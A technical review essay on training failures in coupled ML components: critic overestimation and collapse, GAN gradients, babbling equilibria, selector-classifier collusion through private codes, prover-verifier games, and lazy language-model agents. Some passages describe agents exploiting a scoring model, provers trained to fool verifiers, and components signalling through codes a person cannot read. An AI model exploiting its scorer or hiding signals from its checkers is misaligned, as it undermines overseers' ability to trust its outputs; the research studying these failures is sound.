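Some critics score each action directly, and the actor moves towards the highest-scoring actions. This favours actions whose scores are overestimated. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher of the two scores is 10.56 on average. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2025) explains that the critic also trains on targets that include its own estimates for later states, so errors can spread and grow.

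In 2018, Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the training targets. An action then looks too good only if both critics overrate it. With the same errors as before, the lower of two estimates for one action averages 9.44, so the method tends to underestimate. Underestimating is usually safer, because the actor doesn't seek out actions with low scores. But using two critics doesn't help when both make the same mistake.

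*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, 2026) describes a failure that paired critics did not prevent. The actor chose drug doses for a simulated tumour. After learning to imitate a good dosing schedule, it cured the tumour in all 30 test runs. When training continued with SAC, another actor-critic method, the cure rate fell to 0% within 1,000 updates. The same thing happened with TD3, and with a penalty for departing from the original schedule. The retrained actor gave low doses from the start and kept the tumour stable. It left far fewer resistant cells than constant maximum dosing, so it would look competent to anyone who didn't know a cure was possible.

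Dimitrov and Spigler then compared the collapsed critic's scores for the curative dose and the collapsed actor's dose in each state along the curative schedule. The critic scored the actor's dose higher in 96% of the states. They call this consistent with a critic-driven failure, but not proof of one.

The critic estimates the return from one dose followed by the current actor's choices. If that actor would never complete the cure, the critic may be correct to score a single curative dose below a low one. The actor also trains towards whatever the critic scores highly, so we should expect the two to agree by the end, whichever went wrong first. Checking the critic's scores against real outcomes around the time of the collapse would give better evidence.

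Kumar and colleagues made such a check in a simulated auction. A bidder entered five auctions in a row against a rival that always bid 5. It paid for each win immediately but received the value of its wins only at the end. Near the collapse of one run, they examined a state with two auctions left:

| Current bid | Value in simulation | Value according to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 (loses) | about 10 | about 0 |
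| Just above 5 (wins) | about 15 | about −5 |

The critic wrongly ranked losing bids above winning ones, which pushed the actor towards losing. Judging by the figures, it predicted almost no future reward after either outcome, so only the immediate cost of winning separated the two. Once an actor loses every auction, all its returns are zero, and it cannot learn from them how to recover.

This check covers one state in one run, and critic errors were not the only cause of collapse. REINFORCE, which trains the actor on actual returns without bootstrapping, also collapsed at some learning rates. But when Kumar and colleagues limited the size of updates and made the actor's output function smoother, REINFORCE maintained a reward of around 20 out of 25 in every run at the two larger update sizes, while five of the six actor-critic runs at those sizes still collapsed.

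A critic's errors can also change how a language model writes. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) studies a critic initialized from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, but a critic must predict the outcome from unfinished ones. The mismatch gave early tokens advantages that were too high, and the actor's answers became shorter until it no longer reasoned at length. Training the critic on a fixed actor's answers before joint training reduces the problem, and *VAPO* (2025) uses the same method.

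*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems using only a frozen critic's predictions as the reward. The model first overtook one trained by ordinary PPO, then lost the gain. We would expect this if the actor first benefited from what the critic had learned and later exploited the critic's errors.

### How a separate critic shapes the data

Even when the actor and critic use fully separate networks, the critic can still influence which states the agent visits, because its estimates affect the actor's choices and those choices determine the states.

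Garcin and colleagues tested this by giving only the critic an extra objective, which made its features reflect differences in value more closely. The actor's features then also carried more information about value. In PPO, the actor extracted about the same fraction of this information as before, but the agent visited states whose observations contained more of it. The critic had therefore influenced the actor through the data. Performance generally got worse, although one additional objective for the actor reversed the loss.

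A critic used mainly as a baseline can dominate the actor even though a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because training takes one noisy step at a time and each step affects the data for the next. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) analyses this problem when one actor trains in several environments that the critic can't tell apart.

Suppose a good action earns 10 and a bad one earns 8 in the first environment, and in the second they earn 2 and 0. If the actor chooses each action half the time, the shared critic's best estimate is 5. The bad action then has an advantage of +3 in the first environment, and the good action has an advantage of −3 in the second. Averaged over both environments, the advantages are still +1 for the good action and −1 for the bad one, but a run of samples from the first environment can reinforce the bad action. If the critic's input identifies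 the environment, it predicts 9 or 1, and every sample moves the actor in the right direction. In simulated control tasks, critics with this information consistently led to better results.

### Collapse without a dominant critic

A critic can also be too inaccurate to guide the actor. *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's critic was barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps in the reasoning tasks it studied.

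Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a related problem they call value flattening. They stopped a language model partway through its answers and sampled at least 128 continuations from each point to estimate the chance of success. This chance often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's prediction hardly moved. Such a critic provides little information about which steps in an answer helped. If it predicts the same value throughout, every token gets the same advantage.

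Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the training target. Every token in an answer has the same target R, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The average squared error over the answer is

(v̄ − R)² + variance of the predictions,

where v̄ is the average prediction. For a correct answer, predictions of 0.2 and then 0.8 give 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, while a constant 0.5 gives only 0.25. The loss on a single answer therefore penalises variation.

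This can't be the whole explanation. If 80% of the answers with the same beginning fail, 0.2 is the best single prediction for all of them at that point. With enough data and a flexible critic, the same loss would lead to the correct, varying values. Li and colleagues point to a second cause. Neighbouring tokens have nearly identical contexts, so they produce similar updates that can make their predictions more alike.

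Their remedy trains the critic at only three or four widely spaced points in each answer. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 37.6% to 45.6%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 48.5% to 50.5%. Three randomly placed points gave the smaller model only 36.6%, so using fewer points isn't enough without the wide spacing.

Developers can also train the critic faster. *T1* (2026) measures critics by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. In one set of runs, increasing the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the actor's raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11.

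In other cases, the actor fails while the critic remains informative. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks on Atari games and simulated robots. In the game Phoenix, the actor's features gradually lost variety until the actor gave the same, nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. The critic's features were still varied when this happened, so the critic had not caused the collapse.

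PPO's limit on policy changes did not prevent the collapse. The limit stops an update from pushing an action's probability in a given state further once that probability has changed enough. But when different states have nearly the same features, updates for one state also change the actor's behaviour in the others. A penalty on changes in the actor's features prevented the collapse in Phoenix and one other game.

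### What language models gain and lose without a critic

Since 2024, many developers have replaced the critic with GRPO, which uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as the baseline. This removes the critic's errors and the need to train a second large model. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that critic-free methods often perform better when the critic is poorly fitted. The main drawback is less detailed feedback, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

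Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. They describe each method by its alignment c, which is how closely its average gradient points in the right direction, and its noise ν. With a batch of B attempts, the expected alignment of one update is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B).

A critic can reduce the noise ν, but its errors can also reduce c, and a larger batch corrects only for the noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 100 attempts per batch, PPO's alignment is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.45. With 1,000 attempts, PPO's is 0.76 and GRPO's is 0.85. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 433 attempts per batch.

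The language-model results followed this pattern. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO tied or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 or more. On longer terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. To reach one level of accuracy on these tasks, PPO needed 91 GPU-hours and GRPO needed 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computing time.

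These results may favour critics more than ordinary practice would, because Wei and colleagues let their critics see information hidden from the actor, such as reference answers or grading tests. They also ran each terminal experiment with only one training seed. PPO's advantage also depended on limiting the critic's role, since GRPO overtook PPO more often when PPO relied heavily on bootstrapping.

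Other evidence suggests that the quality of the critic matters more than whether there is one. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with critics needed fewer samples than those without, and that critics that generate text eventually outperformed conventional ones. VinePPO replaces the critic's predictions with sampled continuations, so it keeps the detailed feedback without needing a learned critic. It outperformed PPO and reached the best scores of simpler methods up to three times as fast.

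### When a discriminator is too good

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also uses one component's scores to train another. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a sample is real. After training, people usually keep only the generator. An actor normally also gets a reward from the task, but a generator learns about real data only through the discriminator.

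An accurate discriminator can leave the generator with almost no gradient. In the original design, the generator minimises log(1 − D). The discriminator computes D from a logit ℓ as D = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), and the rate at which D changes with ℓ is D(1 − D). By the chain rule, the gradient of the generator's loss with respect to the logit is

−1/(1 − D) × D(1 − D) = −D.

If the discriminator confidently rejects a sample, with D = 0.001, the size of this gradient is only 0.001. The generator learns least from its worst samples. A common alternative is to minimise −log D, whose gradient is

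−1/D × D(1 − D) = −(1 − D).

| Discriminator's output D | Gradient size, original loss | Gradient size, alternative loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both losses push the logit of any one sample in the same direction, but the alternative loss gives much more weight to samples that the discriminator rejects.

*From GAN to WGAN* (Weng, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it. Under the original GAN loss, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates. Weng sees a dilemma, because a poor discriminator gives the generator inaccurate feedback and a very good one gives it almost none.

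Ian Goodfellow, who introduced GANs with colleagues in 2014, did not consider a strong discriminator a fault in itself. The best possible discriminator outputs D = p/(p + q), where p is a sample's probability density in the real data and q is its density among generated samples. An output of 0.8 therefore means that the sample is four times as likely in the real data as among generated samples. Training the generator depends on this ratio, and only the best possible discriminator estimates it correctly. Goodfellow therefore recommended letting the discriminator become as accurate as it can and changing the loss if its gradient vanishes.

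The alternative loss fixes the gradient at the logit, but that gradient reaches the generator only if the logit changes when the generated samples change. Weng shows how the distance measure behind the original loss can fail here with an example in which real samples lie on one line and generated samples on a parallel line. That measure has the same value however far apart the lines are. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other, shrinks steadily as the lines approach. A Wasserstein GAN trains its discriminator to estimate this distance, typically with five discriminator updates for each generator update, so a better discriminator should give the generator a more useful gradient.

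## Why does one of two cooperating players stop contributing?

Game theorists use signalling games to study cooperation through messages. A sender sees something the receiver can't and sends a message, and then the receiver acts. Even when both players would gain from communicating well, these games have an equilibrium in which the message means nothing.

### The babbling equilibrium

Suppose the sender sees the result of a fair coin toss and the receiver has to guess it. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows their average payoff, which is the same for both:

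| Sender | Receiver follows the message | Receiver always guesses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the toss | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always sends "heads" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium, the sender reports honestly and the receiver follows the message. The bottom-right corner of the table is another, because the sender earns 0.5 whatever it sends if the receiver ignores the message, and the receiver earns 0.5 whatever it guesses if the message never varies.

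Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and the same argument applies to any game where messages don't directly affect payoffs. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the sender's interests differ from the receiver's. A babbling equilibrium always exists in this model, and it is the only equilibrium if their interests differ enough.

A game can have a babbling equilibrium without training ending there. Suppose the sender sends "heads" with probability ½ + s after heads and ½ − s after tails, and the receiver guesses heads with probability ½ + r after "heads" and ½ − r after "tails". The average payoff is then ½ + 2sr, so its slope is 2r with respect to s and 2s with respect to r. Both slopes are zero when s and r are zero, but if s and r have the same sign, however small, both move further from zero. From random starting values, training will almost always move away from babbling.

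Players can get stuck when the coin is uneven. If it lands heads 90% of the time and the message is uninformative, the receiver does best by always guessing heads. The sender's slope is then zero because the message doesn't affect the guess, just as a retriever's gradient is zero when the reader ignores its documents. Guessing tails after a given message improves accuracy only if the sender is more than nine times as likely to send that message after tails as after heads. Smaller improvements in the message don't raise accuracy, so the pair can stay at 90% although 100% is possible.

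Experiments in which networks invent their own signals suggest that whether a receiver uses a message also depends on what other information it has. In the image-guessing games of Lazaridou and colleagues and of Bouchacourt and Baroni, receivers could not beat chance without the message, and they learned to use it. Receivers largely ignored the message in the games of Lowe and colleagues, where both players could see the payoffs.

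### When a selector and a classifier collude

In 2016, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a method, known as selective rationalisation, for training text classifiers whose predictions come with explanations. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a text. Another network, the classifier, predicts the label from those words alone. The selected words are supposed to be the reason for the prediction. The training data has labels but doesn't mark which words are important. Training lowers the classification loss, with penalties for selecting too many words or scattered ones.

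This design is appealing because unselected words never reach the classifier. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes this as a guarantee that they contribute nothing to the prediction. But the selector reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words the selector picks.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case in which the selector picks a comma from every text of one class and a full stop from every text of the other. The classifier can then label every text correctly from the punctuation. The selector has done the classification, and the classifier only decodes the result. The punctuation is a private code, because a person who reads the selected comma learns nothing about why the text belongs to its class.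 A related problem, concept leakage, affects models built around human-readable concepts.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports signs of such codes in trained systems. The researchers made collusion easier by giving the selector a label that another network had predicted from the full text. On short reviews of a beer's appearance, the system was 87.0% accurate, almost the same as a classifier that read the full text. A separate classifier that read only the unselected words was 85.8% accurate, compared with 83.1% for the words left over by a random selection. The selector had therefore left out more of the evidence than a random selection would, but the words it chose still conveyed the label.

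People had marked the relevant sentences in the longer reviews. Giving the selector the predicted label raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1% but made the explanations worse, as the share of selected words that people had marked fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.

The paper's remedy adds a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words. Training penalizes the selector unless this network's loss exceeds the main classifier's by a set margin. A comma code would be penalized because it leaves all the evidence unselected. On the longer reviews, the remedy brought the share of marked words back to 85.7%, with an accuracy of 86.2%.

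The remedy depends on a short selection being able to hold most of the evidence. In a task of matching questions about software, informative words were plentiful, and the unselected words scored 48.4 on a ranking measure, compared with 48.6 for the selected words. The penalty also can't rule out every code between the selector and the classifier. The selector could pick all the evidence and add a comma or a full stop as a signal, and the classifier could then read only the punctuation.

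Chang and colleagues used competing selectors instead. Suppose one selector picks words from positive reviews, while a rival picks words from negative reviews, trying to make its selection look as if it came from a positive one. A discriminator tries to tell their selections apart. Picking commas doesn't help the first selector, because the rival can pick them too. A word like "delicious" is more useful. If it appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the rival can include it at most 5% of the time. The proof that this prevents collusion assumes that, within each class, words occur independently and the selectors choose each word independently. Real text breaks the first assumption, and a selector that reads the whole text can break the second.

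### When poor selections lock themselves in

Interlocking is a different failure, in which the classifier adapts to poor selections and so makes better ones look worse. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* illustrates it with a text of two sentences, where the first is more informative. The losses for both players are:

| Selector | Classifier fitted to sentence 1 | Classifier fitted to sentence 2 |
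|---|---|---|
| Picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If the selector picks sentence 2 and the classifier has adapted to it, the loss is 2. The loss would fall to 1 if both switched, but it rises to 10 if only the selector switches and to 20 if only the classifier does. In the fair-coin game, by contrast, a babbling player loses nothing by trying something else.

A gradual change doesn't help either. If the selector picks sentence 1 with probability p, the average loss is 20 − 19p with the first classifier and 2 + 8p with the second. Below p = 2/3, the second classifier, which is fitted to sentence 2, has the lower loss, and that loss rises with p. Training therefore pushes a selector that starts anywhere below 2/3 towards always picking sentence 2, the worse sentence, if the classifier keeps adapting to the selector.

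The paper proves a general version of this. For any fixed classifier, the average loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities. At each point, the loss with the best classifier is the lowest of these lines, which makes a concave curve with its low points at the ends. The theorem also allows the curve to be straight, which would remove the trap. This would happen if a single classifier could handle each sentence as well as a specialist. The severity of the trap therefore depends on how badly a classifier does on selections it hasn't seen.

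To avoid the trap, the researchers added a second classifier that reads every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities. The selector learns from this classifier's loss and from a penalty on disagreement between the two classifiers. The second classifier is dropped after training. Its loss is convex in the sentence weights, and so has no trap, if the loss curves upwards strongly enough as the weights change and a classifier fitted to slightly different weights does almost as well as the best one. It is hard to know whether a deep network meets these conditions.

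In one experiment, researchers trained the classifier on only the first sentence of each beer review before joint training began. The task was to judge the aroma, which the first sentence almost never mentions. After 20 rounds of this pre-training, the ordinary system picked the first sentence in 80.5% of test reviews, compared with 41.5% for the new system. When the task was to judge how the beer felt in the mouth, the ordinary system picked it in 100% of reviews and the new system in 97.0%. A version that learned from the weighted sentences alone also failed, although in theory it should not interlock. The researchers suspect that the classifier's gradients had become too small.

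Interlocking can be hard to detect from accuracy. The researchers also added punctuation to the first sentence as a misleading clue to the label. At the strongest setting, the ordinary system picked the first sentence 99.9% of the time when judging aroma, but it was still 83.3% accurate, compared with 84.2% on unaltered reviews.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, kept the selector and classifier from adapting to each other. They froze each candidate selector, trained a new classifier for it from scratch, and scored the result. A genetic algorithm then created new candidates by combining and randomly altering the best selectors. The method needs enough computing power to train a classifier for every candidate, and one run on a set of social media posts took about 78 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for ordinary methods.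 The selected words agreed more closely with those people had marked as hateful, scoring 42.6 on a 100-point scale compared with 36.2 for the best earlier method, but the classification score fell from 73.9 to 69.7.

A new classifier can learn a comma code as easily as an old one, so this method doesn't prevent collusion. Some of the results suggest that collusion occurred. On the social media posts, the selector learned to pick no words from harmless posts, so an empty selection was enough to identify the class. In an artificial task, a reader would need three particular characters to identify a text's class. The system was 99.0% accurate with an average of 2.3 characters, so the choice of characters probably revealed part of the answer.

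### Provers and verifiers

A selector and a classifier can collude because they share a goal. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies players whose goals partly conflict. A verifier answers yes-or-no questions, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. A more capable prover sends it one message about each question. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", even when the correct answer is "no".

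For example, the question might be whether a maze has a way out. The verifier can't solve large mazes, but it can check a route that the prover sends. The verifier's rule is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is "no". Accepting every route that reaches the exit and nothing else is both complete and sound.

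In this theory, each player chooses a strategy, which in practice means a setting of its network's weights. The players can choose at the same time, or one can commit first while the other responds as well as it can. They can also see the particular question before, between or after these choices. This gives eight possible orders:

| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
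|---|---|---|---|
| Question comes before the verifier's choice (four orders) | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Prover withholds information |
| Both players together, then question | Yes | No | Verifier may ignore the prover |
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | None |

The verifier can become trivial when its strategy is chosen after the question is known. If the strategy has to work for only one maze, and that maze has an exit, "always answer yes" gives a loss of zero. The verifier then needs no help from the prover, but its rule is useless for deciding whether another maze has an exit.

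If the prover commits first, it does best by withholding information. Suppose half of all mazes have exits. A verifier that responds as well as possible will give "yes" an average probability of 50%, however informative the messages are. If the messages are uninformative, the probability is 50% every time and the prover's loss is 1 bit. If they move the verifier to 80% half the time and 20% the other half, the prover's average loss is (0.32 + 2.32)/2 = 1.32 bits. If they reveal the answer completely, the loss is infinite, because the verifier sometimes gives "yes" a probability of zero. This result depends on the loss being logarithmic. If the loss were the probability of "no", it would average 0.5 in all three cases, and the prover would have no reason to withhold anything.

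When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, before seeing the question, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is babbling, in which the prover sends useless routes and the verifier ignores them. Neither player has a reason to change alone, because the prover gains nothing from sending useful routes that will be ignored and the verifier gains nothing from checking useless ones.

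Babbling stops being an equilibrium if the verifier commits to a rule first, before seeing the question. If it commits to accepting only valid routes, the prover's best response is to send a valid route whenever one exists, which gives the verifier a loss of zero. An unsound rule would give a higher loss because the prover would exploit it, and an incomplete rule would do the same because the verifier would reject some correct answers. It doesn't matter whether the prover sees the question before or after choosing its strategy, since the verifier's rule is already fixed.

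The proof assumes that the verifier has access to a rule that is complete and sound for every question, and that the prover can find the proofs the rule requires. It also assumes that the players reach an exact equilibrium, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

Anil and colleagues proved that training succeeds in a much simpler game, where the prover can reveal a bit or withhold it but can't lie. Gradient descent on both players reaches the sound protocol if the verifier learns faster. If the prover's gradient also accounts for how the verifier will react, the prover learns to withhold the bit.

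In a harder test, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign. It could examine only parts of the image, and the prover's message told it where to look. To reduce the chance that the verifier would learn to ignore the messages, the researchers first trained the prover to recognise the answer itself. After joint training, they froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, and it rejected 99% when they optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. These figures come from the best of four runs, at the best point in training, because the verifier's performance fluctuated.

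Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that the theorem fails when the verifier can make random choices and occasional errors. Soundness requires the verifier to be hard to fool on every question, but its loss is averaged across questions. If one kind of question is very common, the verifier can lower its loss by handling that kind well while becoming easy to fool on the others. Ruling out errors would prevent this, but it would limit the verifier to problems whose answers have short proofs it can check.

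They restored the result by replacing the average loss with the loss on the worst question and allowing several rounds of messages. In their game, a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. The difficulty is now in training, because a sample of questions may not include the worst one. They propose adding an adversary that searches for it. They also extend the theory to two provers that the verifier can question separately.

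Their experiments directly tested whether the verifier used the prover. When the task was to decide whether two networks of points have the same structure, verifiers did better with a trained prover than with one that sent random messages. The gap was largest for verifiers that were too weak to solve the problem alone but strong enough to benefit from help.

The researchers also used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to check programs for bugs. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone had come to reject most programs. Its accuracy rose a good deal when they corrected the training method.

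### Lazy language-model agents

The two players can also be language-model agents working towards the same answer. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which a planner and a reasoner take turns on mathematics problems. The planner is meant to break the problem down and the reasoner to do the calculations. Both roles use the same weights but different instructions.

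After training, the reasoner often returned a blank or copied the planner. In one example, the problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner did the whole calculation but overlooked the repeated E, so it got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner sent a blank turn and then repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues blocked all attention to the text of one turn in every layer of the model. They defined the turn's influence as the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next turn with and without the block. In the untrained system, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew.

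This measure covers only a turn's effect on the next turn, so it can miss effects that appear later. It also doesn't distinguish useful from harmful influence, since a planner's mistake has a strong effect if the reasoner copies it.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training objective. ReMA uses a version of GRPO that divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, to avoid favouring long attempts. Suppose two attempts start the same way and both succeed, one in two turns and the other in four. If their turns are otherwise equal, each turn of the shorter attempt gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the longer one gets 1/4, so training reinforces the shorter attempt more strongly. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied turns were shorter on average, so this weighting would have favoured them.

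When both attempts fail, the paper's formula implies that training discourages the shorter one more, although the paper says the bias still favours short attempts. A negative advantage gives the shorter attempt a weight of −1/2 and the longer one −1/4. The overall effect depends on the balance of successes and failures. Another likely cause is that ReMA gives every turn in an attempt the same reward. If the planner solves the problem alone, training reinforces the reasoner's blank turns along with the planner's useful ones.

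Removing the division by turns reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it. The full remedy also rewards each turn for its influence on the next, averaged over similar turns in other attempts. It also trains the reasoner to discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it when this helps. When another model scored each turn instead, training collapsed after 30 steps, apparently because the agents learned to exploit the scores.

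On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the results for a 7-billion-parameter model were:

| System | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agents | 75.0% | 375 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% | 372 |
| Trained with ReMA, plus a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% | 378 |
| Full remedy | 78.4% | 392 |

The number of correct answers fell by three after ReMA's training and rose by six with the prompt. With 500 problems, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so neither change is good evidence that laziness affects accuracy. Testing all the systems on the same problems reduces the noise in the comparison, but scores can also vary between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The full remedy's lead of 20 problems over ReMA is more substantial. If the two systems' results differed on 80 problems, this lead would be about 2.2 standard errors.

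The results across seven mathematics benchmarks are stronger evidence that the remedy helps. Averaged over these benchmarks, it beat ReMA by 5.3 to 6.5 points and a single agent trained with GRPO by 2.4 to 4.4 points across the three model sizes tested. ReMA did worse than the single agent at every size.

Not all of these gains can be attributed to correcting laziness, because Zhang and colleagues gave the reasoner additional worked examples, which GPT-4o had helped to write, to teach it to restart. Without the restart training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 50.6%. Without the reward for influence, it fell to 45.3%, still higher than ReMA's 42.6% but lower than the single agent's 48.6%.

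## How can one tell whether a component is doing any work?

Most tests of a component address one of five questions. Does its output vary with its input? Can a probe, a small classifier trained on that output, recover the expected content? Does the system's result change if the component's output is swapped for its output on a different input? Would replacing the output with a correct value improve the result? Does the system do as well when retrained without the component?

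| Test | Uninformative component | Ignored component | Redundant component | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation with the input | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Probe for expected content | Detects | Misses | Misses | Usually misses |
| Value from another input | Detects | Detects | Misses if the system still uses it | Misses |
| Correct value | Detects if the rest can use the value | Detects if the old value was wrong | Misses | Detects if the result gets worse |
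| Retraining without the component | Detects | Detects | Detects | Misses |

The tests work best in combination because a single test can detect a fault without identifying it. For example, shuffling can't distinguish an uninformative component from an ignored one, but checking whether the component's output varies can.

### Does the output vary with the input?

In a variational autoencoder, the KL term is the easiest measure of variation, but it can be large even when every input gets the same code. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced a measure that avoids this problem. For each dimension of the code, they calculated the variance, across the dataset, of the mean that the encoder outputs for each input. They called a dimension an active unit if this variance was above 0.01.

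By this threshold, one of their models used only 19 of its 50 dimensions on handwritten digits. They had two reasons to trust the threshold. The variances fell into two widely separated groups, so a somewhat different threshold would have given much the same count. Removing all the inactive dimensions also changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats. But the removal test didn't show that the active dimensions mattered. The measure also misses an encoder that keeps its mean constant and conveys information through its variance.

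Mutual information covers that case, but it is hard to estimate. One method compares each code with the code distributions of N inputs, including the input it came from. This estimate can't exceed ln N, which is 4.16 nats for 64 inputs. Song and colleagues tested nine models on face photographs, and the estimates all fell between 3.84 and 3.99 nats, while the KL terms ranged from 41 to 459. The estimator's ceiling seems a more likely explanation for the similar estimates than the models encoding equal amounts of information.

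### How definitions of posterior collapse disagree

Definitions of posterior collapse differ in which distribution must match the prior. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021) use the exact posterior, which equals the prior when the decoder ignores the code. Razavi et al. (2019) and Kinoshita et al. (2023) use the encoder's distribution, so their definitions miss cases where the decoder ignores an informative code. He et al. require both distributions to equal the prior. They call it model collapse when the exact posterior equals the prior and inference collapse when the encoder's distribution does, and they found that one can occur during training without the other.

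Definitions also differ in how close the match has to be. Trained networks rarely match the prior exactly, so *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) counts a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior is below ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. The paper sets δ to 1% and tries many values of ε.

The next table applies two values of ε and the active-unit threshold to four invented dimensions. In the first two dimensions, the means follow a normal distribution and the code has a total variance of 1. In the last two, the encoder's variance is 1 for every input.

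| Encoder's mean | Active-unit test | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with variance 0.005 | Inactive | Not collapsed | Collapsed |
| Varies with variance 0.02 | Active | Not collapsed | Collapsed |
| 3 for 0.5% of inputs, 0 for the rest | Active | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 3 for every input | Inactive | Not collapsed | Not collapsed |

None of the four dimensions matches the prior exactly, so a definition that requires exact equality would count none as collapsed. The last dimension carries no information, yet it passes both KL tests. The third fails both, although it might be essential for one input in 200.

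The KL term and the number of collapsed dimensions can also conflict in real models. Lucas and colleagues trained a 200-dimensional model on handwritten digits with its noise variance fixed at 10. At ε = 0.01, 90% of its dimensions had collapsed, but its KL term was still 28.8 nats, or about 1.4 nats for each remaining dimension. On face photographs, lowering the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 raised the KL term from 213 to 484 nats, which suggests less collapse, but it also raised the share of collapsed dimensions from 3% to 33%. On Omniglot, one of the models that Song and colleagues compared with their own had about 15 times the KL term but only about half as many active dimensions.

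Song and colleagues argue that one threshold can't suit all inputs, because some need much more information in the code than others. They propose a threshold that varies with the input. But their formal definition gives every training example the same threshold and lowers it only away from the data, so it doesn't solve the problem for the training examples.

### Can a probe read content that the system doesn't use?

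A successful probe shows that information is present, but the rest of the system may not use it. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied language models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. Earlier researchers had decoded such vectors from the model Coconut and found what looked like a search along several paths through a graph. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model without the feedback loop that supposedly produced it. When they removed the vectors from Coconut, its accuracy on the graph task fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%, although strongly amplifying parts of the vectors could still change its answers.

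Probes are also poor at finding private codes, because someone has to decide in advance what to look for. A probe trained on the captions in Lazaridou and colleagues' image game could show that a caption mentions a hat, but not what else the listener had learned to infer from the caption.

### What should replace the component's output?

When researchers remove or replace a component's output, they often call it an ablation. The replacement might be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input. Researchers can also block access to the output, as Zhang and colleagues did with the turns of their language-model agents.

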